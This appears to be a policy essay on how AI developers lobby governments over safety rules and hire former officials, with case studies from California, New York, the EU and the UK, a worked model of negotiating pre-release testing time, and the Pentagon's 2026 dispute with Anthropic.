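| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause catastrophic harm | Judge whether the company took reasonable care | "Reasonable care" |

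Wiener said at the time that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, though not all of them, so the link between lobbying and the final wording is about as well documented as such links are. It is less clear that the change was against the public interest.

The first row of the table matters most for precaution. The earlier text would have let the state penalise a developer for careless testing before anyone was hurt. The later text would usually have made the state wait until harm had occurred, although it could still have asked a court to order a company to stop something dangerous. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials who prescribed them in advance would probably choose badly, and that the threat of liability would make companies careful. This is a serious argument about expertise, but it is weakest for the worst disasters, because no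 company could pay for the damage.

Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did several Democratic members of Congress. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it covered the largest models regardless of how they were used and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. OpenAI had mainly argued that such rules should be federal and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Newsom knew what the companies wanted, but his stated reason differed from OpenAI's, and the public record cannot show how much the companies' lobbying mattered.

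SB 53, which California passed a year later, also lost a safeguard before it passed. A version from the summer of 2025 would eventually have required large developers to undergo outside audits. Lawmakers removed the requirement shortly before the final vote. Technology companies had fought compulsory audits in other bills, but unless a legislator explains the decision, this sequence of events doesn't show that lobbying caused it.

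### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law has no such ban, and its maximum penalties are a tenth as large.

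Industry groups had lobbied against the bill. Soon after the June vote, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised it as too broad and said that fines of millions of dollars for minor violations could endanger smaller companies. The lower penalties are consistent with his complaint, but also with Hochul's stated aim of matching California, where the limit is similar. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws the week before, which gave her another reason to avoid a stricter law than California's.

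Removing the release ban was the more important change, because the ban was the only part of the act that would have kept a dangerous model from the public. Legislators kept the deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's and which companies would probably have removed if they had dictated the final text. The history is consistent with successful lobbying, but California's example alone could explain most of it.

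### The EU's Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice in several rounds between November 2024 and July 2025. Birhane and colleagues claim that the Code became weaker at each stage, until its protections for human rights were optional. The third draft did move risks to fundamental rights onto a list that developers only had to consider. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had called the Code's requirements unworkable a few weeks earlier, and Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, had called the Code a step in the wrong direction. The drafters also held separate workshops for model providers, which gave the companies a chance to press their objections.

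Some clauses, however, were not weakened. The final text still requires developers to assess four catastrophic or large-scale dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, although the trade association CCIA Europe had objected to compulsory outside assessments. The claim that the text was diluted is therefore stronger for human rights than for the dangers that most concern supporters of precaution. General complaints such as Kaplan's are also weaker evidence of lobbying's influence than Anthropic's letter in California, because they can't be matched to a particular change.

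Companies had already tried to narrow the AI Act itself. One European expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to broaden the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for the most advanced models. The French developer Mistral, which a former minister had helped to found, wanted its own exemption. The final Act gave the industry part of what it asked for by exempting open-source models from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

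### Federal pre-emption and the order on model review

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A national rule could be as strict as any state's, but pre-emption without a national rule would remove state precautions without replacing them.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers who voluntarily worked with federal testers should get relief from state AI laws. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban only partly matched OpenAI's proposal, because it did not require developers to cooperate with federal testing in return. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

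The idea returned in December, when President Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Birhane and colleagues say that the order banned state regulation of AI. Tanglis and O'Grady more accurately call it an attempt to do so, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The episode is better evidence of lobbying's limits than of its power. Much of the industry wanted pre-emption and had the president's support, yet it could not get the ban through the Senate, and California and New York kept their laws.

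The 2026 executive order on model review provides a clearer comparison, because the dispute was partly over how many days of access the government could have before a model's release. Trump reportedly postponed a signing planned for May. The limit then fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR.

Officials could have completed the three-month trial in the invented case within the original limit, but not within 30 days. However, some of Trump's own advisers may have wanted a shorter review because of competition with China, in which case the companies' request perhaps only gave them a convenient figure.

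### When developers ask for regulation

Developers sometimes lobby for new rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they supported California's SB 813. Under the bill, the state would approve private organisations to check developers' safety practices. The original version would have let a developer that passed use its certificate as a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models.

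Two experts in Wei and colleagues' study suggested selfish reasons for companies to support regulation. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because this costs it nothing and forces competitors to catch up. It may also support regulation when a rival is behaving in a way the public dislikes. A third expert thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. A company can have more than one of these motives, and a law's effects don't depend on why the company supported it.

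Stigler's theory fits SB 813 rather badly. Certification would be voluntary, so a small rival could still sell its models without it, though with less protection in court. Weak checks are a more likely problem. If a lenient organisation certified a careless developer, the victims of an accident could lose a lawsuit they would otherwise have won, and the public would get little precaution in exchange. If the checks were strict, developers would have a strong incentive to take precautions that no law requires. The bill's value therefore depends on how closely the state supervises the organisations it approves.

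### Capture as an argument against a regulator

Some critics think the risk of capture is a reason not to create a central AI regulator. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that because the subject is so technical and officials know less about it than developers do, officials find it hard not to defer to the companies they regulate, even if nobody is corrupt.

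He worries more about other industries. He thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, but that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have reason to fear competition from AI. A single agency with power over every frontier model would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. They might, for example, ask it to require a licensed professional to review an AI system's legal or medical answers. This kind of regulatory capture would make the rules stricter and harm the frontier developers.

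Ball would instead have the government authorise several competing private bodies to oversee developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. SB 813 is based on a similar idea. Developers could choose the most lenient body, starting a race to the bottom. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards, with the government overseeing the private bodies. But the government would then need much of the expertise that he doubts a regulator could maintain. Wei and colleagues also list private regulators among the intermediaries that companies can capture.

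Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as negligence and fraud rules, which courts apply to new technologies case by case. He argues that early laws about a specific technology tend to favour its largest companies, because they are the best organised to influence them. A general rule against negligence is harder for a developer to rewrite. But courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed, so this approach gives up precaution to avoid capture. That may be a good choice for defamation by a chatbot, but it is a bad one for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

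Capture would also be a risk without a regulator. The American government restricted Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 without one, and its framework for reviewing models came from private talks with developers. An agency that publishes its drafts and reasons at least lets outsiders compare the text before and after a company's request, as they could with SB 1047. The agency's staff would still need enough expertise to judge whether the request was technically justified.

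## Who moves between governments and AI developers

Many people with this expertise work for a government and a developer at different times in their careers, and a few work for both at once. The risk depends on the kind of move. A former minister can probably get a developer a meeting with the government, whereas a former tester can explain how officials score a bioweapons test.

| Move | What the new employer gains | Main risk to precaution |
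|---|---|---|
| Official to a developer's policy team | Contacts, and knowledge of how officials think | The developer learns which demands officials would drop |
| Official to a developer's technical, safety or security work | Skill in testing or protecting models | The government loses testers, and the developer learns their methods |
| Politician to adviser, director or lobbyist | Access to people in power | Ministers and legislators hear too much from one side |
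| Developer's employee to government | Knowledge of how developers build and test models | Loyalty to a former employer, or shares in it |
| One person in both at once | Expertise that neither side has to give up | Conflicting duties, or recusal from the work the person knows best |

### The counts

As of 3 August 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior Biden administration officials who had gone to AI companies. The watchdog group's researchers searched for people who had held senior posts in the executive branch and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board, then checked each person's work history against professional biographies and government records.

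The group defines an AI company very broadly, including chipmakers, defence firms, start-ups, industry lobbying groups, consulting firms with AI clients, holding companies and venture capital funds that invest prominently in AI. An official who joined an investment fund therefore counts the same as one who joined OpenAI to deal with a safety institute. Nine days later, the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) gave figures for some of the companies: 22 people at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic account for a little over a third of the list. The group also counts three people at Palantir, a data company with large defence contracts, but describes only two, so the figures may contain small errors.

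The count covers only officials who joined AI companies and has no comparison group, so it doesn't show what share of senior officials did so, or how many went to banks and universities instead. Suppose that 2,000 senior officials left and 98 of them, about 5%, joined AI companies. If 5% of people with similar qualifications outside government also joined, AI companies were not especially keen to hire officials, but if only 1% of those people joined, the companies probably were.

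Even then, nobody would know whether the moves had changed a government decision. To find out, researchers would have to compare an agency's decisions before and after its officials left, or compare agencies that lost many people with agencies that lost few. The Revolving Door Project lists only Biden's officials because it has a different aim, which is to keep these people out of senior posts in the next Democratic administration, especially in AI policy and procurement.

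### Officials who join policy teams

Dean Ball, who advocates private oversight bodies, was a senior White House adviser in 2025 and the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan. He then joined a think tank. In June 2026, Axios reported in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* that he would lead a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. The team works on catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, job losses and the relationship between developers and governments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*.

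NIST renegotiated its testing agreement with OpenAI partly to fit the Action Plan, so Ball's own plan helped shape an agreement with the company he now works for. He presumably knows what the drafters meant and where they compromised. However, he had left the White House the year before and had publicly criticised both the industry and the government. It is not publicly known whether he has dealt with his former office on OpenAI's behalf.

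Many of the former Biden officials at OpenAI and Anthropic worked in national security. The Revolving Door Project names Sasha Baker, who served at the Defense Department and the National Security Council and now works on national security policy at OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan, another former defence official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Anthropic has hired Tarun Chhabra and two other former National Security Council staff. It also hired Joel Meyer from the Department of Homeland Security, and he now heads its work with civilian federal agencies.

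Some of these jobs involve supplying models to the government more than arguing about regulation. An agency that comes to depend on a developer's products may hesitate to restrict them.

OpenAI is also hiring people to work on policy in the states, which have passed most of the binding AI rules in the US. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, will oversee policy in the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, will do the same in the Southeast. Neither moved directly from government, since Schumer came from Amazon and Harvill-Childs from Meta. Schumer also has a connection to government through her father, who leads the Democrats in the Senate.

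Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is harder to classify. He was an aide in Obama's White House and later a justice of the California Supreme Court. In 2025, while running a think tank, he co-led a study that informed California's SB 53. In January 2026 he joined the independent trust that is supposed to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Later that year he left the trust to become the company's first global affairs chief, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. A list of former officials would include him as a former aide and judge but leave out his work on the study and the trust, which matters more to Anthropic. The company had endorsed SB 53, so its hiring him is poor evidence that it was rewarding a favour.

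### Officials who join technical and security teams

A safety institute loses most when one of its testers leaves for a company whose models it tests. The Associated Press reported departures from the American centre in November. A list of where the centre's testers went would be a better indicator of the government's ability to question developers than a count of all senior officials.

Journalists have documented the companies' security hires better. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic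 warns of applicants who use false identities and of foreign states that pressure employees.

Former government staff who work in security at AI developers serve the same purpose as a precautionary rule if they stop a foreign state from stealing a dangerous model. Their old agencies may lose their expertise, but a security chief has little reason to argue with a safety institute about how long a test should take.

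### Politicians as advisers, directors and lobbyists

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and set up the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. He now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs Anthropic's external affairs. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reports that the British appointments committee barred both men from lobbying for two years. It argues that companies want more than access from such people. Booth-Smith knows how the civil service handles AI policy and what worries officials, and he can use that knowledge without speaking to them.

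George Osborne, a former UK chancellor of the exchequer, has joined OpenAI. He left the government in 2016, years before it had an AI safety institute, so he can offer political experience and contacts but no inside knowledge of how officials test models.

In the United States, Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. The company had quarrelled in public with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*. Anthropic may have hoped that Liddell would improve relations, but the administration put export controls on the company's best models that June. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

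Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in June 2024, according to OpenAI (2024). The 2026 executive order let the agency's director decide which models the government sees early. Nakasone had left the agency by then, but he knows how it works.

Former legislators more often work as lobbyists or consultants. Fang's *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists* names nine former members of Congress, three of whom have worked for OpenAI: Laphonza Butler as a consultant, and Cheri Bustos and Norm Coleman as registered lobbyists. Fang also writes that AI firms have hired hundreds of former officials, but he does not explain how he got that figure.

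### From developers into government

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the American testing centre. Unnamed sources told the Washington Post that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, as relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The White House had only then realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's summary of the same reporting.

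*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department chose Chris Fall instead of Burns, who had not finished joining. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had chosen a different direction. The explanation about Anthropic therefore rests on anonymous sources, although it fits the timing, since the Pentagon had recently labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

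A government might reasonably worry that a former Anthropic employee would be lenient towards Anthropic or still own its shares. It could address both concerns by requiring recusal and the sale of any shares. The reported objection seems to have been to the company itself, since the same administration employed people from the wider industry. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm whose co-founder helps fund the campaign for light regulation.

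Both men, like much of the industry, pushed for federal pre-emption of state AI laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). But they may have believed in it before they took office. Sacks has since moved to the president's council of science advisers, which Trump has asked to report on AI's risks.

When Burns was removed, the centre lost a director who had worked at two of the companies it tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, resigned in July.

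### Serving both at once

Matt Clifford wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), described these events in a letter to Parliament.

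Clifford's appointment at Anthropic became public on 2 September. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he would manage the company's relations with governments outside North America. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked whether the government considered any conflict of interest too serious for recusal to solve. By 6 September Clifford had decided to resign. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, while the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. In a letter sent the next day, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (House of Commons, 2026), MPs described the job as "a global lobbying role" and questioned the decision to let him hold both posts.

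McDonald let Clifford stay as interim chair until 6 November, but on stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic in that period, and it had to report to the department every two weeks. McDonald expressed confidence in these terms but did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve. ARIA funds research and does not regulate developers, so the main risk was that Anthropic would gain money or information rather than escape a safety rule.

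Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, studying how to make AI systems do what people intend. He later served on Anthropic's oversight trust and left it when he joined the American safety institute in 2024, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). At the institute he worked on evaluating frontier models.

In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the committee that oversees safety across the company. He remains a senior technical adviser to the government's testing centre. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had also joined the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there.

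As a government adviser, Christiano will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models, including those of other companies. The wider recusal makes sense, because OpenAI would benefit from knowing how its rivals' models performed. But evaluating models is the centre's main technical task and one of Christiano's specialities, so the centre loses his help on the work where it probably needs him most.

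Recusal also doesn't remove his knowledge of the government's tests. That knowledge could help OpenAI prepare for them, or help its safety committee notice a danger that the company's own tests missed. If he persuades the committee to delay a risky model, his move will have made OpenAI more cautious.

### Cédric O and the EU AI Act

Cédric O was France's digital minister from 2019 until May 2022. France chaired the member states' talks on the AI Act during his last months in office, and that May it circulated a draft that included duties for general-purpose AI. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French developer Mistral in April 2023, with O as a founding adviser. He bought shares for less than €200 through his consulting firm. The French press estimated their value at about €23 million after Mistral raised money that December.

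In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for binding duties on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. In September, the French government put him on its expert committee on generative AI, along with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. O was advising the government on AI while he owned part of a company that the government's decisions could affect.

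By November, negotiators were discussing binding rules that would be strictest for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy objected, and proposed in a joint paper that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. This suited Mistral, which wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models alone. The three governments got only part of what they wanted, since the final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models.

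O had a financial interest in weaker rules, he argued for them publicly, and his former government took a position close to his. Showing that he caused that position is much harder. Germany and Italy took the same position, and he had never held office in either country. Germany had its own developer to protect, Aleph Alpha. President Macron had wanted French technology champions for years, and Mensch could make Mistral's case himself. O has said he respected the limits that France's ethics authority placed on contact with his former colleagues.

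France's shift between the draft of May 2022 and the joint paper of November 2023 suggests that O may have influenced its position. But in 2022 France was chairing the talks and had to find a compromise, and Mistral did not yet exist for it to protect. Stronger evidence would be a record of O asking for the November position and a French official crediting him with it, as Senator Wiener credited Anthropic for changes to California's SB 1047. O left office almost a year before Mistral existed, so he can't have favoured the company as minister in the hope of a job there.

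### Why people move

Pay is the most obvious reason people leave government for AI developers. City AM reported that Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, accumulated Meta shares worth more than $19 million while he ran the company's global affairs. Few officials can expect that much, but a specialist who can test frontier models could work for several rich companies and usually only one safety institute.

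Many of the officials who left government did not choose to leave. A new president replaces most political appointees, so many of the Biden officials on the Revolving Door Project's list would have needed new jobs in 2025. The Revolving Door Project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may also have pushed out senior career officials who had planned to stay, but argues that such people could find work outside AI and government relations, so their choice of employer is still revealing. That argument is fair for a general manager or a lawyer, but less so for an expert in AI security, whose skills are most useful to the companies that build the models.

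Political conflict can make a government job less attractive. Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, planned to leave in June 2026, when his boss was in conflict with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the government's response to AI. Axios described his departure as a further drain on the administration's technology staff. The testing centre's staff also had reasons to be discouraged that year, including the ban on publishing their assessments.

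Technical staff may also want to work with the models. A developer's researchers can study a model during training and try to fix problems they find. That appeals even to people who think the companies are moving too fast.

Some people join a developer hoping to make it safer. When Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee, he said that alignment remained a difficult technical problem and that rapid progress had made the committee's responsibility more important. The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people who would challenge its assumptions. Ball's team has a mandate to help OpenAI's leaders shape policy on frontier AI, which could mean stricter internal rules, better lobbying or both. Officials who move to improve safety take the same knowledge of the government's methods with them as those who move for money, but they may use it differently.

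## Does hiring former officials weaken a government's bargaining position?

A government's bargaining position is what it can expect from a negotiation, given its alternatives, its information and the credibility of its threats. A developer that hires the government's former officials might gain an advantage in all three. The argument that such hiring weakens the government has four premises:

1. Governments and developers settle safety terms partly by negotiation.
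2. The result depends on each side's outside option (what it gets if the negotiation fails), on what it knows about the other side, and on whether its threats are credible.
3. A developer that hires former officials learns the government's limits, gains access to its staff, and acquires influence over officials who hope for similar jobs. The government loses expertise.
4. The government gets nothing of equal value in return.

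The Revolving Door Project makes a simpler version of this argument, calling the revolving door "another tool in the AI industry's toolbox" for getting what the industry wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". The British MP Alex Sobel has said he is concerned that technology companies may be hiring former senior politicians to water down regulation.

Some economists reject the last premise. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) describes a 1995 paper in which Salant showed that job moves can help regulators and managers cooperate, which increases investment and leaves society better off. De Chiara and Schwarz add that an official may accept a lower government salary if a well-paid private job is likely to follow. Michael Kratsios's plan for short "tours of duty" in government relies on much the same bargain.

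### A worked negotiation

Suppose a safety institute and a developer are negotiating how many weeks the institute may test a new model before release. The institute has no legal powers, but another part of the government could restrict the model. If the talks fail, the developer expects a 50% chance of a 24-week restriction, an average delay of 12 weeks, so it will accept up to 12 weeks of testing. The institute will accept no fewer than 4 weeks, because a shorter test would find so little that it would rather refuse than let the developer advertise the model as tested.

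Both sides prefer any number between 4 and 12 to no agreement. If $g$ is the government's minimum, $c$ is the company's limit and $s$ is the share of the range between them that the government wins, the number of weeks is

$$w = g + s(c - g)$$

With an equal split, $s$ is ½ and the institute gets 8 weeks.

Now the developer hires a former official who knows how to get a restriction lifted after 16 weeks instead of 24. Refusing the institute's terms would now delay the developer by an average of 8 weeks, so its limit falls to 8 and an equal split gives 6. If the former official instead reveals that the institute would settle for 4, and the developer can make a final offer, it offers 4 and the institute accepts.

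Hiring a former official can also help the government. Suppose the official knows that ministers are more willing to restrict the model than the developer thought, and convinces the developer that the chance of a restriction is 7 in 12. The developer then expects an average delay of 14 weeks, so its limit rises to 14 and an equal split gives 9.

| What the hire changes | Government's minimum | Developer's limit | Weeks of testing |
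|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no hire) | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Resistance becomes cheaper | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Developer learns the minimum and can make a final offer | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Developer becomes convinced that the threat is real | 4 | 14 | 9 |

The effect of hiring a former official on the government's bargaining position depends on what the developer believed beforehand. An honest former official weakens that position if the government was bluffing, and strengthens it if the developer had underestimated the government.

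Keeping the minimum secret also helps the institute less than it seems. Suppose the developer can make a final offer but thinks the institute's minimum is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 8 weeks. An offer of 4 would save the developer 8 weeks compared with its limit of 12, but has only a 50% chance of success, so the average saving is 4 weeks. An offer of 6 would save 6 weeks and succeed 75% of the time, for an average of 4.5. Offers of 2 and 8 average 2.5 and 4, so the developer offers 6. If a former official revealed that the true minimum was 4, the developer would offer 4 instead, and the institute would get two weeks less.

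But if the true minimum were 8, the institute would reject the offer of 6 and the model would go untested. A developer that knew the minimum would have offered 8. So a government has good reason to hide a low minimum, but may do better if the developer knows a high one.

The amount of testing an institute can do depends on its staff as well as the number of weeks it has, so it could lose a large part of its testing without conceding anything in the negotiation. An institute with five testers can do 40 tester-weeks of work in 8 weeks. If two of them leave, it can do only 24, and the remaining three would need more than 13 weeks to do all 40, which is over the developer's original limit. A full team cut from 8 weeks to 6 could still do 30 tester-weeks of work, so in this example losing two testers does more damage than losing two weeks.

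### How much is open to negotiation

In the United States, the terms of release were negotiable in mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released their most powerful models after talks with many agencies that were sometimes at odds, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The export controls on Anthropic followed a report from Amazon that users could get around a model's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. Government and industry had not agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials should act. One unnamed source told Axios that an agreed scale of severity might have made the controls unnecessary.

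Inside knowledge is especially valuable when the standard is unwritten. A former official can explain which weaknesses worry the government and which agency will win an internal argument. But a developer also learns these things by negotiating. Altman called the talks over GPT-5.6 "a very productive process" and said OpenAI would learn how to do better next time. Even a developer that never hired a former official would know more about the government's limits by its second or third release.

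Developers may also influence the standard itself. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators said the companies' warnings about their own models seem partly intended to shape the safety rules that would apply to them. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. In the worked example, a developer that chose what counted as a test could concede all 8 weeks and still learn little that would delay its release.

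Requirements set by law leave less to negotiate. In the worked example, if a law required at least 6 weeks of testing, the developer would gain nothing by learning that the institute would privately settle for 4. Similarly, no official can trade away New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

So the argument is strongest for voluntary agreements such as those in the US and the UK. It is weaker for the EU and the American states with binding laws, where a former official can help mainly with questions of interpretation and enforcement.

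### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even where terms are negotiable, the government may have enough leverage that a few hires don't matter. The best recent test is the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, although the usual roles were reversed. The company wanted to restrict how the government used its model, and the government wanted the restrictions removed.

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that Claude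 was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

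Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

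Hegseth had a good outside option because another leading developer was willing to sell to him. Anthropic could also afford to lose the agreement, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. That was roughly 0.5% of its annualised revenue, which Goldman put at over $19 billion. The wider ban was a much greater threat. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

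Anthropic still did not give in. The department insisted on every lawful use, and Anthropic would not agree to that whatever the department threatened. In the worked example, this would mean that no number of weeks was acceptable to both sides. A strong outside option helps a party get better terms only when some agreement is possible.

The government also made its own threats less convincing. Labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk treated it as a danger to the military, whereas invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated it as essential. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract wording. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use the model, so the government evidently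 still needed Anthropic for some purposes.

#### The two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. On 27 August, the federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and the court found no evidence of such a risk. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. The court stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

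On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The judges decided, two to one, that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they accepted the company had "noble intentions" but held that the designation depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

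The appeals court also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each military use of Claude. It concluded that he had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. The department had kept pursuing a deal after Amodei published essays on AI safety, which the judges took as evidence against retaliation. The California court had concluded from the same continued negotiations that the government did not really fear sabotage.

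Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, so the Pentagon benefited from it for months before the judges decided whether it was lawful.

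The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

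#### What the dispute shows about leverage

Anthropic's former national security officials did not prevent the ban, and neither did Chris Liddell, a former Trump aide who joined its board the same month as the ultimatum. We can't tell from one case what would have happened without them, and they may have helped arrange the April talks. But the episode is good evidence that hiring former officials doesn't protect a developer from a determined government.

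A government that can bargain well when it buys a model may be less able to obtain precaution. Competition between developers helps the Pentagon as a buyer because it can go to a rival. The same competition works against a safety institute that asks for more time to test a model, because the institute cannot test a rival's model instead and the developer worries that the rival will release first.

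The institute also depends on cabinet members and the president to threaten a developer on its behalf. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax", the Los Angeles Times reported, so a developer might doubt that he would punish it for refusing two more weeks of testing. But his administration did restrict Mythos and Fable over a safety concern. Altman said after the GPT-5.6 talks that a developer should be confident in its safety claims, because otherwise "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

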